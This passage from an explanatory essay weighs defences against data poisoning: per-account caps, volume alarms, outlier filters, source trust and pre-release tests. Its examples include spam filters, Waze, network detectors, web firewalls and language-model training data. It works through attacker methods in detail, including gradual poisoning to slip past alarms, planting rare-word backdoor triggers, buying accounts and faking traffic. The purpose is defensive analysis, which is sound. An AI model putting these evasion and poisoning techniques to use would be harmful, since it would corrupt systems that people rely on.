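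*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to language models, which generate one token at a time. An attacker who changes an early token can affect everything after it, so a separate guarantee for each token isn't enough. The paper also distinguishes between preventing any change and preventing a particular harmful one. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, with 60 votes for "Add", 30 for "Pipette" and 10 for a dangerous word. An attacker can change the answer by switching 16 votes from "Add" to "Pipette", but would have to switch 26 votes to make the dangerous word win.

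Voting among many models could guarantee some of an agent's calls to outside software against an attacker who modified up to 0.5 per cent of the training data. In tests with actual backdoors, voting reduced the attack's success rate from between 40 and 48 per cent to below 6 per cent. The main drawback is that many models have to run to produce each answer.

### Why the guarantees need a maximum

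Differential privacy and voting both assume a maximum number of poisoned examples and offer no useful protection without one. The factor exp(*k*ε) in the differential privacy bound grows without limit as *k*, the number of poisoned examples, increases. With voting, an attacker who controls more than half of the models can choose every answer. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting defences assume the attacker's examples are few compared with the whole training set. The method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* calculates the worst possible attack on a very small model exactly, but the operator must still specify how many examples the attacker can alter.

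A cap on reports per account helps the provider limit *k*, the number of reports an attacker can contribute. If each account can contribute five reports and the attacker has *A* accounts, *k* is at most 5*A*. The provider still has to estimate *A*, and its best evidence is the price of accounts.

With voting, the provider could send all of an account's reports to the same model, so that each account could change only one vote, however many reports it sent. Levine and Feizi's rule instead sorts examples by content, so a spammer could vary his wording to reach a different model each time. If reports were sorted by account, he would need about 200 accounts to overturn a lead of 400 votes, which would cost $52 at $0.26 each.

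### When one example belongs to several people

Caps also assume that each example has one contributor. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) examines training data that belongs to several people at once, such as an email with a sender and several recipients. The paper is about protecting privacy, but an operator who uses caps against poisoning must also decide whose data each example is.

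Ganesh and colleagues give a small example in which four people exchange five emails, and one person sent or received four of them. If each person may appear in at most two training examples, only two of that person's four emails can be used, so the training set can hold at most three of the five. Choosing the largest permitted set is easy when every example has one owner. They proved that it becomes NP-hard when examples have several owners, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

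A simpler procedure starts with the examples that have the fewest owners and accepts each one unless an owner has already reached the cap. One test applied it to 1.9 million abstracts of scientific papers, treating each paper's authors as its owners. With a cap of two per author, it kept 370,019 abstracts, or about a fifth. With a cap of three, it kept 475,831. An exact method kept only about 1 per cent more in each case, so the cap caused nearly all of the loss. The procedure also favours papers with few authors, so a model trained on the selection learns less from large collaborations.

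A spam report has at least two contributors, the person who wrote the message and the person who labeled it as spam. If the mail provider limits only the number of reports per reporter, a spammer can still get unlimited text into the training data by sending padded messages that honest readers report. If it also limits the number of reports per sender, a cap of five would discard 995 reports when 1,000 readers report the same newsletter. The provider may therefore need a much higher cap for senders than for reporters.

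Counting a message against its recipients as well would let a spammer use up a reader's allowance by sending her mail, and the provider would then ignore her reports. An operator should count an example only against people who chose something about it, but it can be hard to establish who they are. Ganesh and colleagues assume that the records already show whom each example belongs to, and point out that determining this is difficult for photographs in which somebody first has to identify the faces.

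### What a cap costs active honest users

The figure of 500 accounts to submit 2,500 reports leaves out the honest reports that the provider also discards under the cap. If fewer honest reports remain, the spammer needs fewer hostile ones to reach the same share.

Suppose 4,000 honest people send one report each, 1,000 send three each and 100 send 30 each, for a total of 10,000. The spammer wants to supply 20 per cent of the accepted reports.

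| Cap per account | Honest reports kept | Hostile reports needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 84 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 7,500 | 1,875 | 375 |
| 1 | 5,100 | 1,275 | 1,275 |

A cap of 30 discards no honest reports here and still forces the spammer to obtain 84 accounts. A cap of five discards a quarter of the honest reports, all from the 100 most active people, so the spammer needs 375 accounts instead of the expected 500. A cap of one discards nearly half of the honest reports. The right cap depends on how many reports honest users send, so the provider should measure that first.

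The lost reports may also be better than average, since some of the most active people, like the security specialist who reports 200 frauds in a day, know what to look for. Under a fixed cap, the provider keeps discarding most of his reports however often he is right. With an influence limiter, he gains influence as his reports prove accurate, so the provider's total loss from limiting him has a fixed upper bound. But an account with a long record of accurate reports is also more useful to a thief, who can do about as much harm with it as its owner did good.

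## Volume thresholds in deployed systems

A cap limits what each account can do, but the provider may not know how many accounts one attacker has. The provider can still learn something from totals, such as how many accounts have reported the same sender or how many reports have arrived today. A volume threshold is a total at which the system changes its behavior.

A minimum threshold makes the system ignore a signal until enough different sources have sent it. A maximum threshold stops the learning, or passes the data to staff, when volume jumps. A rate limit only slows each source down.

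| Threshold | Example in the mail filter | Attacker it stops | Attacker it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Ignore reports about a sender until 50 accounts have reported it | One person with a few accounts | A script with 50 accounts |
| Maximum | Stop training when reports reach twice the normal daily number | Someone who sends 10,000 reports in a day | Someone who sends fewer, or sends them slowly |
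| Rate limit | Accept ten reports a day from each account | A script that sends thousands from one account | Someone with many accounts or plenty of time |

### A minimum of 50 accounts

Suppose someone marks a competitor's newsletter as spam from his own account and three family members' accounts. The provider ignores all four reports because they fall below its threshold. He could open the other 46 accounts he needs by hand, but he might well give up first.

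*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang et al., 2015) found that one simple script could register 1,000 accounts a day with the navigation app Waze. At that rate, registering 50 accounts would take a little over an hour, and phone verification at $0.26 each would cost $13.

The attacker can also use the same 50 accounts against other senders. If each account reports the same 50 senders, all 2,500 reports count. A cap on reports per account would force him to buy more accounts, but the minimum would not add to his costs as long as he used them in groups of 50.

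Honest reports count toward the threshold, so an attacker may need to add only a few. If the threshold is 50 reports and 45 readers have already complained about a newsletter, five hostile reports are enough to make all 50 count.

### An alarm at twice the normal volume

The provider receives 10,000 honest reports on an ordinary day, so an alarm set at twice the normal volume goes off at 20,000. A spammer who sends 2,500 reports in one day brings the total to only 12,500. He could send almost 10,000, nearly half of the day's data, without setting off the alarm.

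In general, an alarm that rings at *k* times the normal volume allows an attacker's share of up to

1 − 1/*k*

To keep an attacker's share of the data below 10 per cent, the provider would have to set the alarm at about 1.11 times the normal volume. But the number of honest reports also varies. If the daily total follows a bell curve with a mean of 10,000 reports and a standard deviation of 1,000, an alarm set at 11,100 would go off about once a week without any attack. An alarm set at 12,500 would go off only about twice a year, but would let an attacker supply a fifth of the data. The attacker could supply an even larger share on a public holiday, when few honest people send reports, unless the provider adjusted the alarm for the date.

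The provider can make the alarm more sensitive by counting each button separately. Only 500 of the 10,000 honest reports are presses of "good", so an alarm set at twice that number goes off at 1,000. A spammer who sends 2,500 false "good" reports in a day sets it off, and has to send fewer to avoid triggering it again.

### Spreading the reports over time

Whether slowing down works depends on how long a window of past reports the provider trains on. Suppose the spammer spreads *R* reports evenly over *d* days, the window covers the latest *w* days, and honest people send *h* reports a day. When he finishes, the number of his reports in the training set is *R* if the window is at least as long as the attack, and *Rw*/*d* if it is shorter. His share is

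*R* / (*R* + *h* × the longer of *w* and *d*)

For 2,500 "good" reports against 500 honest ones a day, this gives:

| Length of attack | Does the alarm ring? | Training window of 1 day | Window of 10 days | Window of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Yes | 2,500 reports, 83% | 2,500 reports, 33% | 2,500 reports, 5% |
| 10 days | No | 250 reports, 33% | 2,500 reports, 33% | 2,500 reports, 5% |
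| 100 days | No | 25 reports, 5% | 250 reports, 5% | 2,500 reports, 5% |

If the spammer needs a large share, for example to change how the filter scores a common word, sending slowly hurts him a lot. Taking 100 days instead of ten cuts his share from 33 to 5 per cent under either of the shorter windows. A 100-day window limits him to 5 per cent however fast he sends.

An attacker who wants to plant a trigger, such as a rare word, needs a certain number of examples rather than a share of the data. A long window helps him because it still holds his first report when he sends his last. If he spreads his reports over 100 days, a one-day window never holds more than 25 of them, but even 25 is more than the 20 messages that made SpamBayes treat an invented word as innocent.

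An attacker can also get around a rate limit by waiting. If each account can send ten reports a day, sending 2,500 reports takes 250 days with one account, ten days with 25 accounts, or one day with 250 accounts. At $0.26 each, the accounts cost $0.26, $6.50 or $65. The provider can slow down extra reports instead of refusing them. Bursztein gives the example of a website that makes people solve a CAPTCHA when they post too often, which slows down busy honest users but still lets them post.

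### Gradual poisoning of a network detector

A volume alarm needs a figure for normal volume. If the provider recalculates that figure from last week's reports, an attacker can raise it by gradually sending more. Suppose the number of genuine reports stays constant and the attacker adds enough to make the total grow by 5 per cent a week. By the fifteenth week he supplies more than half of all reports, although no week's total has been more than 5 per cent above the previous week's.

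Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested a gradual attack of this kind in *ANTIDOTE* on a detector for large computer networks, using traffic records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. The detector learns the main patterns in which traffic on different links rises and falls together. It treats about four of these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic at any moment doesn't fit them.

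The attacker in the study plans to flood a victim with traffic along one network route. Beforehand, he sends extra traffic along the same route, adding the most when the route is already busy. This makes the traffic vary more, so the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal and is less likely to raise an alarm at the flood. To add this traffic, he must control a router or some customers' machines where the route begins.

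The detector missed 3.67 per cent of floods without poisoning, and 28 per cent after one week of extra traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10 per cent. The attacker had to raise the load by about 18 per cent to make it miss half the floods with one week of poisoning. An alarm set at twice the normal traffic volume would not have gone off in either case.

The researchers then tested a method they called Boiling Frog poisoning, in which the attacker starts with a small load and increases it each week. The operator retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding everything the current detector had flagged. When the attacker raised the load by 5 per cent a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15 per cent a week, it missed more than 70 per cent.

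The faster schedule was easier to notice because the detector at first rejected a fairly large part of the extra traffic. With growth of 1, 2 or 5 per cent a week, it rejected only about 5 per cent throughout. An operator watching for sudden jumps in rejected data would have seen little change at these slower rates.

Poisoned data affected the detector beyond its one-week training window because each week's detector selected the next one's training data. A little extra traffic got through in the first week and made the next detector more tolerant, so more got through in the second. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that past models can influence later ones in this way even when the operator keeps none of the old data. The table of training windows assumes that no earlier model selects the reports, so it understates what a patient attacker can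 achieve against a system where one does.

The test of gradual poisoning used simulated traffic because Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady simulated traffic is an easy case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. Their argument is reasonable, but the three-week figure may not hold on a real network. They also built a detector that measures variation with medians, and it rejected more of the poison than the original did.

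Other detectors may resist gradual poisoning better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested one that uses a neural network to monitor the physical state of an industrial system, and found that it withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in a widely used dataset. Physical constraints may limit which readings an attacker can fake, since a tank's level has to agree with the flow through its valves. The result comes from one dataset and doesn't show that a filter trained on text or votes would do as well.

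Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one, for example by running both on the same traffic, to estimate how much has changed. This should expose a sudden attack, but a gradual one changes little between consecutive versions. The provider could also compare the new classifier with one from six months ago, but this would also reveal many legitimate changes, which somebody would have to separate from those caused by an attacker.

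### False traffic jams on Waze

Navigation apps estimate traffic from the speed and position of their users' phones, so the estimates for each road depend on data from strangers and change within minutes. Wang and colleagues tested how easily a stranger could falsify these estimates on Waze. They used software that imitates a phone to report invented positions, and ran the tests on empty rural roads, mostly between 2 and 5 a.m., to avoid affecting real drivers.

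One slow virtual car was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam on an empty road. The same thing happened on 18 more roads in five American states and British Columbia. Waze's minimum was, in effect, a single source. A higher minimum would have stopped this attack, but Waze would have missed a real jam on a quiet road where only one driver had the app open.

On a busier road, the attacker has to outweigh real drivers. By sending different numbers of slow and fast virtual cars past the same place, the researchers worked out how Waze combined their speeds. Their formula for the displayed speed is

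(*S*ₘ × larger group + *S*ₐ × smaller group) / all cars

Here *S*ₘ is the speed of the larger group, *S*ₐ is the average speed of all the cars, and group size is the number of cars. The formula gives extra weight to the majority. Waze showed a jam on a highway when the speed fell below 40 miles an hour. Suppose five real drivers travel at 65 and six virtual cars at 20. The ordinary average is just over 40, but the formula gives 29, so drivers see a jam. With six real drivers and five virtual cars, the formula gives 56 and drivers don't see a jam. Under this rule, an attacker gains a great deal once he has one more car than the honest drivers.

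Waze also required two users in a row to say that an accident or other hazard was "not there" before it removed the report. If anyone thanked the reporter in between, the count restarted, so an attacker could keep a false accident on the map by using another virtual car to send thanks. Google Maps copied these false hazards about two minutes later without checking them, but it didn't copy the false jams.

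A laptop could imitate only about ten phones at once, so the researchers studied the messages that the app exchanged with Waze's servers and wrote a script to send them directly. One server could run 1,000 virtual cars with 2 per cent of its processor time. The researchers drove these cars along a deserted Texas highway at 15 miles an hour, in the middle of the night and from a single internet address. A traffic jam appeared on Waze's map after five minutes and stayed there for the rest of the hour.

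An alarm for unusual volume, or a rate limit on each internet address, could easily have caught this, so Waze either had neither at the time or had set the thresholds too high. An attacker could have got around an address limit by renting more addresses. To make virtual cars harder to pass off as real ones, Wang and colleagues proposed that Waze ask one phone to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and another phone nearby to report it. In their road tests, phones less than 80 metres apart picked up the signal 98 per cent of the time. A script has no radio, so its virtual cars could get such evidence only from each other or from the attacker's own phones. Requiring a minimum number of cars would then come closer to requiring a minimum number of real phones.

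### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

The artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show heavy traffic by pulling a cart of 99 second-hand phones through Berlin at walking pace, according to the Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020). Android Authority reports that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card. According to the prize citation in Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, streets on the map turned from green to red and drivers were sent another way.

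Weckert's phones had separate accounts and SIM cards, so they would have met a minimum of 50 accounts, 50 SIM cards or 50 devices, even though one person decided where they all went. To notice this, Google would have had to count phones that stay close together as one vehicle. That rule would also be right for a bus, whose passengers' phones all report the same slow journey.

Weckert chose 99 as a symbolic number, so the demonstration doesn't establish how many phones Google Maps needed to show a jam. The jam reportedly appeared only when the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. If so, data from real cars would have outweighed data from the phones, as it could on Waze.

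### Training across millions of phones

An attacker finds it harder to outweigh honest users when a system has millions of them. In federated learning, an operator sends the current model to a sample of users' phones, each phone adjusts it using its own data, and the operator averages the adjustments. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that production systems of this kind are more robust to poisoning than earlier papers had implied.

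Having many participants can help protect a system that learns from users' phones. Suppose ten million phones take part, the operator picks 1,000 at random for each round, and an attacker controls 1,000 of the ten million. On average, one of the attacker's phones is picked every ten rounds. Without a limit on the size of each adjustment to the model, that phone could send one large enough to outweigh the other 999. With a limit, it can supply at most a thousandth of the round's total. The attacker would need about a million phones to supply a tenth of the total on average.

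This protection depends on the phones being real. If the operator's server accepts messages from a script, as Waze's did, an attacker may need only a million accounts to imitate a million phones. The protection may also help little against a trigger, because data from honest users' phones hardly ever contradicts it.

### Whether to keep thresholds secret

Operators often keep their thresholds secret. Bursztein recommends a cap per user but gives no figure for it, and he describes part of Gmail's filter only as "a few other secret techniques". He also advises operators to give people who probe a system as little feedback as possible, and to delay it.

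Huang and colleagues are more cautious about secrecy. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Designers should assume that an attacker knows the learning algorithm, though they can more reasonably expect to keep some of the data secret. The Waze experiment supports this view, since outsiders worked out an unpublished rule just by driving virtual cars past a point and looking at the map.

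The two pieces of advice are compatible if the operator treats secrecy as a delay. The length of the delay depends on the kind of threshold. Suppose a spammer knows only that the minimum is between 1 and 1,000 accounts. He can try 500 accounts on one sender, then 250 or 750 on another, and keep halving the range until he finds the exact figure. This takes about ten tests, or ten days if the provider retrains nightly. A test that falls short does him almost no harm, because the provider ignores it. He can also skip the tests and use 1,000 accounts from the start, for $260.

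A secret maximum is more useful, because an attacker who exceeds it while testing sets off the alarm, and the provider may then examine his reports and close his accounts. If he doesn't know whether the alarm is set at 600 or 1,000 "good" reports a day, he has to stay below 600 to be safe, which leaves him fewer than 100 on top of the 500 honest ones. The limit should still be low enough to protect the filter if he learns it, for example from a former employee.

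Keeping the threshold secret also hurts honest users. A reader whose reports never count can't find out why, and outsiders can't judge whether it is fair.

### Small groups and real emergencies

A filter that requires reports from at least 50 accounts cannot learn from a fraud sent to fewer than 50 people. If a fraudster writes to the 30 members of a village club, the filter learns nothing even if all of them report him. Larger groups can also produce too few reports, because few people report what they receive. If 1 per cent of recipients report a fraud, it has to reach 5,000 people before the filter starts to learn from it.

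Spammers can take advantage of this. Suppose a spammer sends 100,000 messages and 1 per cent of recipients report them. If he sends them all from one address, that address collects 1,000 reports. If he divides them among 25 addresses, each collects about 40, and the provider ignores all 1,000. The minimum was meant to exclude hostile reports, but here it excludes honest reports about the attacker. The provider can reduce the problem by counting similar messages together, regardless of address.

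The provider could also set the minimum number of reports as a fraction of the people who received the message. Reports from a small group, such as a village club, would then count, but so would those from an attacker with three accounts in a group of 30. Any rule that accepts reports from a few honest people can be met by a few false accounts. For small groups, the provider may do better to send the reports to staff than to train on them automatically.

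A maximum does harm when a real event causes a surge in reports. If a new fraud reaches millions of people in one morning and 12,000 of them report it, the day's total rises to 22,000 and the alarm stops the training. The filter then doesn't update on the day it most needs to. The provider can't tell from the total alone whether the cause is a new fraud or an attack on the filter, because both produce a sudden rise in reports.

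An attacker may also set off the alarm on purpose. If he sends 10,000 meaningless reports on the morning of his own spam campaign, the provider stops learning and the filter can't adapt to the campaign. With a cap of five reports per account, he needs 2,000 accounts, which cost $520. People have profited from pushing a total over a threshold in other settings. Bursztein describes a Massachusetts lottery that shared out its jackpot whenever the pool passed $2 million, which made a $2 ticket worth about $2.30 on average. A group from MIT bought enough tickets to reach that total three weeks before anyone expected it, to avoid sharing the gains with rival groups. The lottery noticed the purchases because so many tickets came from very few shops.

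The provider can make a false alarm less disruptive by holding back only the reports behind the jump. If 12,000 of the day's 22,000 reports concern one message, it can set those aside for staff to review and train on the other 10,000 as usual. An attacker can make this harder by spreading his 10,000 reports over thousands of senders, so that no single message stands out. The provider could then train that night on reports from long-standing accounts and hold reports from newer accounts until someone has reviewed them.

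## Whether filtering and review can replace a limit

The fourth premise of the argument for a limit is that checking never removes all the hostile data. Otherwise, if the mail provider can hold suspicious reports for review, it might check them all and do without limits. An operator can check data by removing unusual examples, rejecting examples that make the model worse, accepting only trusted sources, or testing each new model before release.

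### Removing unusual examples

An outlier filter measures how far each example lies from the rest and discards the furthest. Suppose an email provider has 10,000 user reports, 300 of them hostile, and discards the 500 whose messages differ most from the average message with the same label. The filter will discard a spammer's reports if he pastes a whole dictionary into each message. But if he keeps his messages closer to the average than the 500 most unusual honest ones, it will discard 500 honest reports and none of his.

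Another common filter discards any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. It would discard a single strange message, but an attacker can get past it by sending six identical copies, because each copy then has five neighbours at distance zero.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang measured how much damage poisoned data can do after outlier filtering. They trained linear classifiers on spam and legitimate email from Enron, and on film reviews from IMDB. The attacker could add poisoned data equal to 3 per cent of the clean data. The defender then used one of five outlier filters to remove 5 per cent of the examples in each class. Even with the filter that worked best, error rose from 3 to 24 per cent on the email and from 12 to 29 per cent on the reviews.

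In one attack, the attacker first picks a bad model he wants the defender to end up with. He then searches for examples that would lead training to that model and that the filters would accept. Some filters discard examples that the trained model fits badly, but they let these through because the poisoned model fits them well. Against a linear classifier with two classes, an attacker provably needs only two different examples, each repeated many times. A provider that counted near-identical messages as one would greatly weaken that version of the attack.

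The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data and the researchers' test messages. When he didn't know the test messages, the strongest attack on the mail filter raised error to 19 per cent instead of 23.7. One filter did much better when the attacker guessed wrongly how the defender trained the model. The same filters had stopped every earlier attack that the researchers tried, so they are worth having. But a limit of 3 per cent combined with a filter would still have allowed most of this damage, so the limit has to be lower.

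*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict a number, such as a loan's interest rate or a house's price. The attacker weighed doing damage against avoiding detection. When the attacker gave most weight to avoiding detection, most of the defences tested left predictions less accurate than having no defence.

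One of those defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the examples with the smallest errors. It works as long as the poison fits the model worse than honest data does. With enough poison, the model shifts so far that honest examples have the larger errors, and TRIM discards those instead. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned examples when they made up about 24 per cent of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of examples to remove, which a real operator wouldn't know. The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, rejects examples that fall too far outside the range the model predicts. It did better than most of the others when more than 20 to 30 per cent of the data was poisoned.

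Poison mild enough to avoid detection moves a model less, so the attacker needs more of it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think he will often accept this, since once he has broken into one sensor he can usually break into many others of the same make with little extra effort. A filter and a limit therefore work well together, because the filter forces the attacker to use mild poison and the limit stops him from making up for that with quantity.

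### Rejecting examples that do harm

Nelson and colleagues, who used word lists to ruin the SpamBayes spam filter, also proposed a defence that tests how each new message affects a filter. It trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares how well they sort 50 other messages. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if adding it made the filter clearly worse.

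In a preliminary test, the defence caught every word-list message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of good messages sorted correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. The effect is visible because the training sets are small. Adding one message to a set of 20 can change many word scores, while adding one to a set of 10,000 can change very few.

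The same defence failed against the narrower attack on one expected message, such as a rival's bid. That attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, and the 50 test messages may contain nothing like it.

Judging examples one at a time also misses the harm that many do together. A spammer could divide his word list among hundreds of messages, so that each did too little damage to be rejected. He would then have to send far more messages, which a limit might stop. Language-model developers have a harder problem, because they can't retrain a large model to test each document, and one document from a set of 250 would probably have no measurable effect anyway.

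### Trusting the source

An operator can instead judge data by its source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model for European languages whose developers removed websites that the European Union had sanctioned, including the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Russian propaganda. The developers also filtered the remaining Russian text by topic. As far as they knew, nobody had filtered propaganda this way before when training a language model.

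Blocking known bad sites doesn't remove the same material from other sites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained staff examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the marked results, because mainstream sites carried such content too. The study covered search results, but a developer who filters web training data by domain would face the same problem.

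A list of good sites is stricter, but outsiders can often write on those sites. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* reports more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian. A developer who excludes every Pravda site but trains on Wikipedia may still take in claims that editors copied from them. Comment sections are a more direct route because, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out, posting a comment requires only the access that a website gives every visitor. The developer therefore has to decide which parts of a page to trust, as well as which sites.

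### A firewall that learns from visitors

A web application firewall checks requests before they reach a website. Most look for signs of known attacks. Others learn what people normally type into each field, such as a username box, and block everything else. These can stop new attacks, but they have to learn from live traffic, which may already include attacks.

*WAPP* (2026), a study by the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, tested how much poisoned data this kind of learning can withstand. After training on 990 clean requests to the login page of a practice website, the firewall blocked all ten test attacks. When about two of the training requests (0.2 per cent) were hostile, it let through 17 per cent of the attacks on average. With about five hostile requests (0.5 per cent), it let through half of the attacks, and with about ten (1 per cent), it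 let through all of them.

So few requests were probably enough because the firewall learned which characters to allow, and an honest username without a quotation mark gives no evidence that quotation marks are dangerous. The attack also did nothing that honest users would notice or complain about. In a pilot test on a similar field, the poisoned firewall still accepted every legitimate username.

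The researchers then added a trust filter, which decides what the firewall may learn from. Among other things, it can:

- discard requests that an existing firewall has flagged, and ban sources that it flags three times
- learn only from requests that the website answered successfully
- wait for at least 50 requests from 50 internet addresses, spread over 12 hours
- accept no more than 30 requests from one address
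- allow a special character only if it appears in at least 90 per cent of the values people enter

The study tested the filter on artificial traffic with 1,080 clean requests and 116 hostile ones. Without the filter, 8 of the 11 rules that the firewall learned would admit at least one attack, and 35 per cent of test attacks got through. With every part of the filter switched on, one rule in nine would admit an attack, and 9 per cent of attacks got through. The study's resilience score, which combines these two measures, rose from 53 to 90 per cent. An older method of profiling web requests scored 62 per cent.

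The filter still let 40 of the 116 hostile requests into training. Much of the improvement came from the 90 per cent rule, which stops a minority of requests from adding a character but doesn't remove any requests.

The limit of 30 requests per address contributed nothing in these tests, and the researchers leave it off by default. This is direct evidence against one kind of limit, but it isn't surprising. A cap of 30 is too high if five or ten hostile requests can poison a field, and an attacker can also use several addresses.

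The 90 per cent rule itself depends on how much data the attacker can send. If no honest user types a certain character, the attacker can get the firewall to allow it by supplying 90 per cent of the values, or nine for each honest one. The researchers tested an attacker who used 60 addresses for more than 12 hours, but the chosen character never appeared in more than half of the values. A script with no limit on its requests could send more values.

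Lowering the threshold makes the firewall more usable but lets an attacker succeed with fewer requests. The study tried several thresholds on 43 legitimate usernames. The last column of the table shows how many requests an attacker would need to add a new character when there are 1,000 honest requests.

| Share of values that must contain a character | Legitimate usernames blocked | Hostile requests needed |
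|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 of 43 | 9,000 |
| 45% | 28 of 43 | 819 |
| 20% | 13 of 43 | 250 |
| 10% | None | 112 |

With the threshold at 10 per cent, the rule still blocked all 13 genuine attacks in the test. A website could use that threshold if it could stop any one person from supplying a tenth of its traffic. A 90 per cent threshold reduces the need to limit how much one person sends, but it turns away most users. On a comment field, it blocked "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few earlier comments contained a comma or an exclamation mark.

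In one test, the default filter blocked every attack even when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate login values and every legitimate comment. An operator therefore has to measure how much legitimate input a filter blocks as well as how many attacks it stops. The results come from practice applications and generated traffic, so the percentages may differ on a real website.

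### A fixed test before release

No matter how the provider selects its data, it can test the finished model before using it. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must sort accurately before launch. The provider can also run the new classifier alongside the old one, then try it on a small fraction of real traffic before releasing it to everyone.

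A fixed test is good at finding broad damage. Suppose it contains 1,000 good messages and the current filter misjudges 20 of them. After the word-list attack, which made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of good mail, the new filter would misjudge about 360. The test can also expose gradual poisoning, because its messages don't change. If each week's filter makes half a percentage point more errors than the last, the error rate on the test rises by 5 points in ten weeks.

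A backdoor can pass the same test without changing any of the answers. If a spammer has trained the filter to treat "zorvix" as a sign of good mail, and no test message contains that word, the poisoned filter gets the same score as a clean one. The provider can't add every possible trigger to the test. There are about 309 million six-letter strings, and the trigger could also be a phrase or a combination of ordinary words.

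Testing on live traffic doesn't solve this problem. If one real message in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and even if it did, one wrong answer among 10,000 would attract no attention. The attacker can also wait until the model has reached all users before sending the trigger.

An operator of SpamBayes could list the words whose scores have changed most and might notice "zorvix" among them. Such a list is much harder to produce for a neural network, which spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of numbers. Operators of neural networks can still test for attacks they foresee. For example, a provider worried about rivals blocking each other's newsletters can add messages from those companies to the test.

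### What one reviewer can check

A person can recognise some attacks that automatic checks miss, but only if that person gets to read them. At about a minute each, one reviewer can check 500 reports in a full working day. A spammer who needs to send 25,000 reports to get past an automatic filter has given that reviewer

25,000 / 500 = 50

days of work. If he sends them all in a single day along with the usual 10,000 honest reports, checking everything that day would take 70 reviewers.

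The provider might train only on reports that the reviewer has approved. This would control the quantity, but only because the reviewer's capacity sets a limit of 500 reports a day. It would be a poor limit, because the attacker's reports would make up 71 per cent of the queue. If the reviewer took reports at random, he would read about 357 hostile ones a day and only 143 honest ones. A cap on each account would keep most of the queue for other people.

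Checking a random sample is better for detecting an attack than for removing it. In a sample of 500 from those 35,000 reports, the reviewer would see hundreds of hostile ones and could tell the provider to stop training. But discarding them would remove only 1.4 per cent of the hostile reports, and the reviewer could miss a smaller attack entirely. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, a sample of 500 has about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one.

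Language models have made reading everything much cheaper. At the price that Zhang and colleagues give for GPT-5.4, reading 25,000 reports of 200 tokens each would cost about $12.50. The model's accuracy then matters more than the number of reviewers. In Tonneau and colleagues' test of propaganda detection, the best language model had an F1 score of 0.73. A model gets that score if, for example, it finds 73 per cent of the propaganda and 73 per cent of the documents it flags are propaganda. Smaller models did worse because they tended to flag documents that discussed a narrative without supporting it.

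Better models will probably raise that score, but some poisoned data has no flaw to detect. The harmless message about watches in the first example of poisoning would pass any review, human or automatic, because its text is honest and its label is correct.

### The case for open web text

Language models are the hardest case for a limit. They learn from billions of pages written by strangers, and most of those pages have no verified author. A rule that accepted only a few pages from each known person would exclude nearly all of them. The excluded pages might include the only account of a local event, the only explanation of a rare software fault, or much of what exists in a small language. Every user would lose some accuracy to prevent an attack that might never happen.

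A limit would also remove more data from some languages than from others. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched a large collection of web text and found that state media made up a substantial share of the data in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8 per cent for Uyghur. If a developer treated all Uyghur state media as one source and limited it to 5 per cent of the accepted Uyghur text, the developer would have to discard about 13 per cent of its Uyghur data. The same limit might remove nothing from a language with more varied sources.

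Developers have other protections. Most planted comments never reach a training set, and Souly and colleagues found that later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor or nearly remove it. A developer could reasonably decide to collect as much text as possible, filter out the worst, and rely on later training to correct the rest.

This is a strong argument against demanding a known author for every page, but a weaker one against limiting what one publisher can supply. A developer can keep billions of pages and still prevent one organisation from supplying a tenth of the pages on a subject. The text removed by such a limit may also add less than its volume suggests, if much of it repeats the same stories. A developer can find out how much a particular limit reduces accuracy by training small models with and without the discarded text. In Uyghur the loss might be too great, and the developer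 may then prefer to keep the state media and look for other sources to balance them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network should be one of the best test cases for whether mass publication can easily corrupt language models. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its sites, about 150 in total, copied material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

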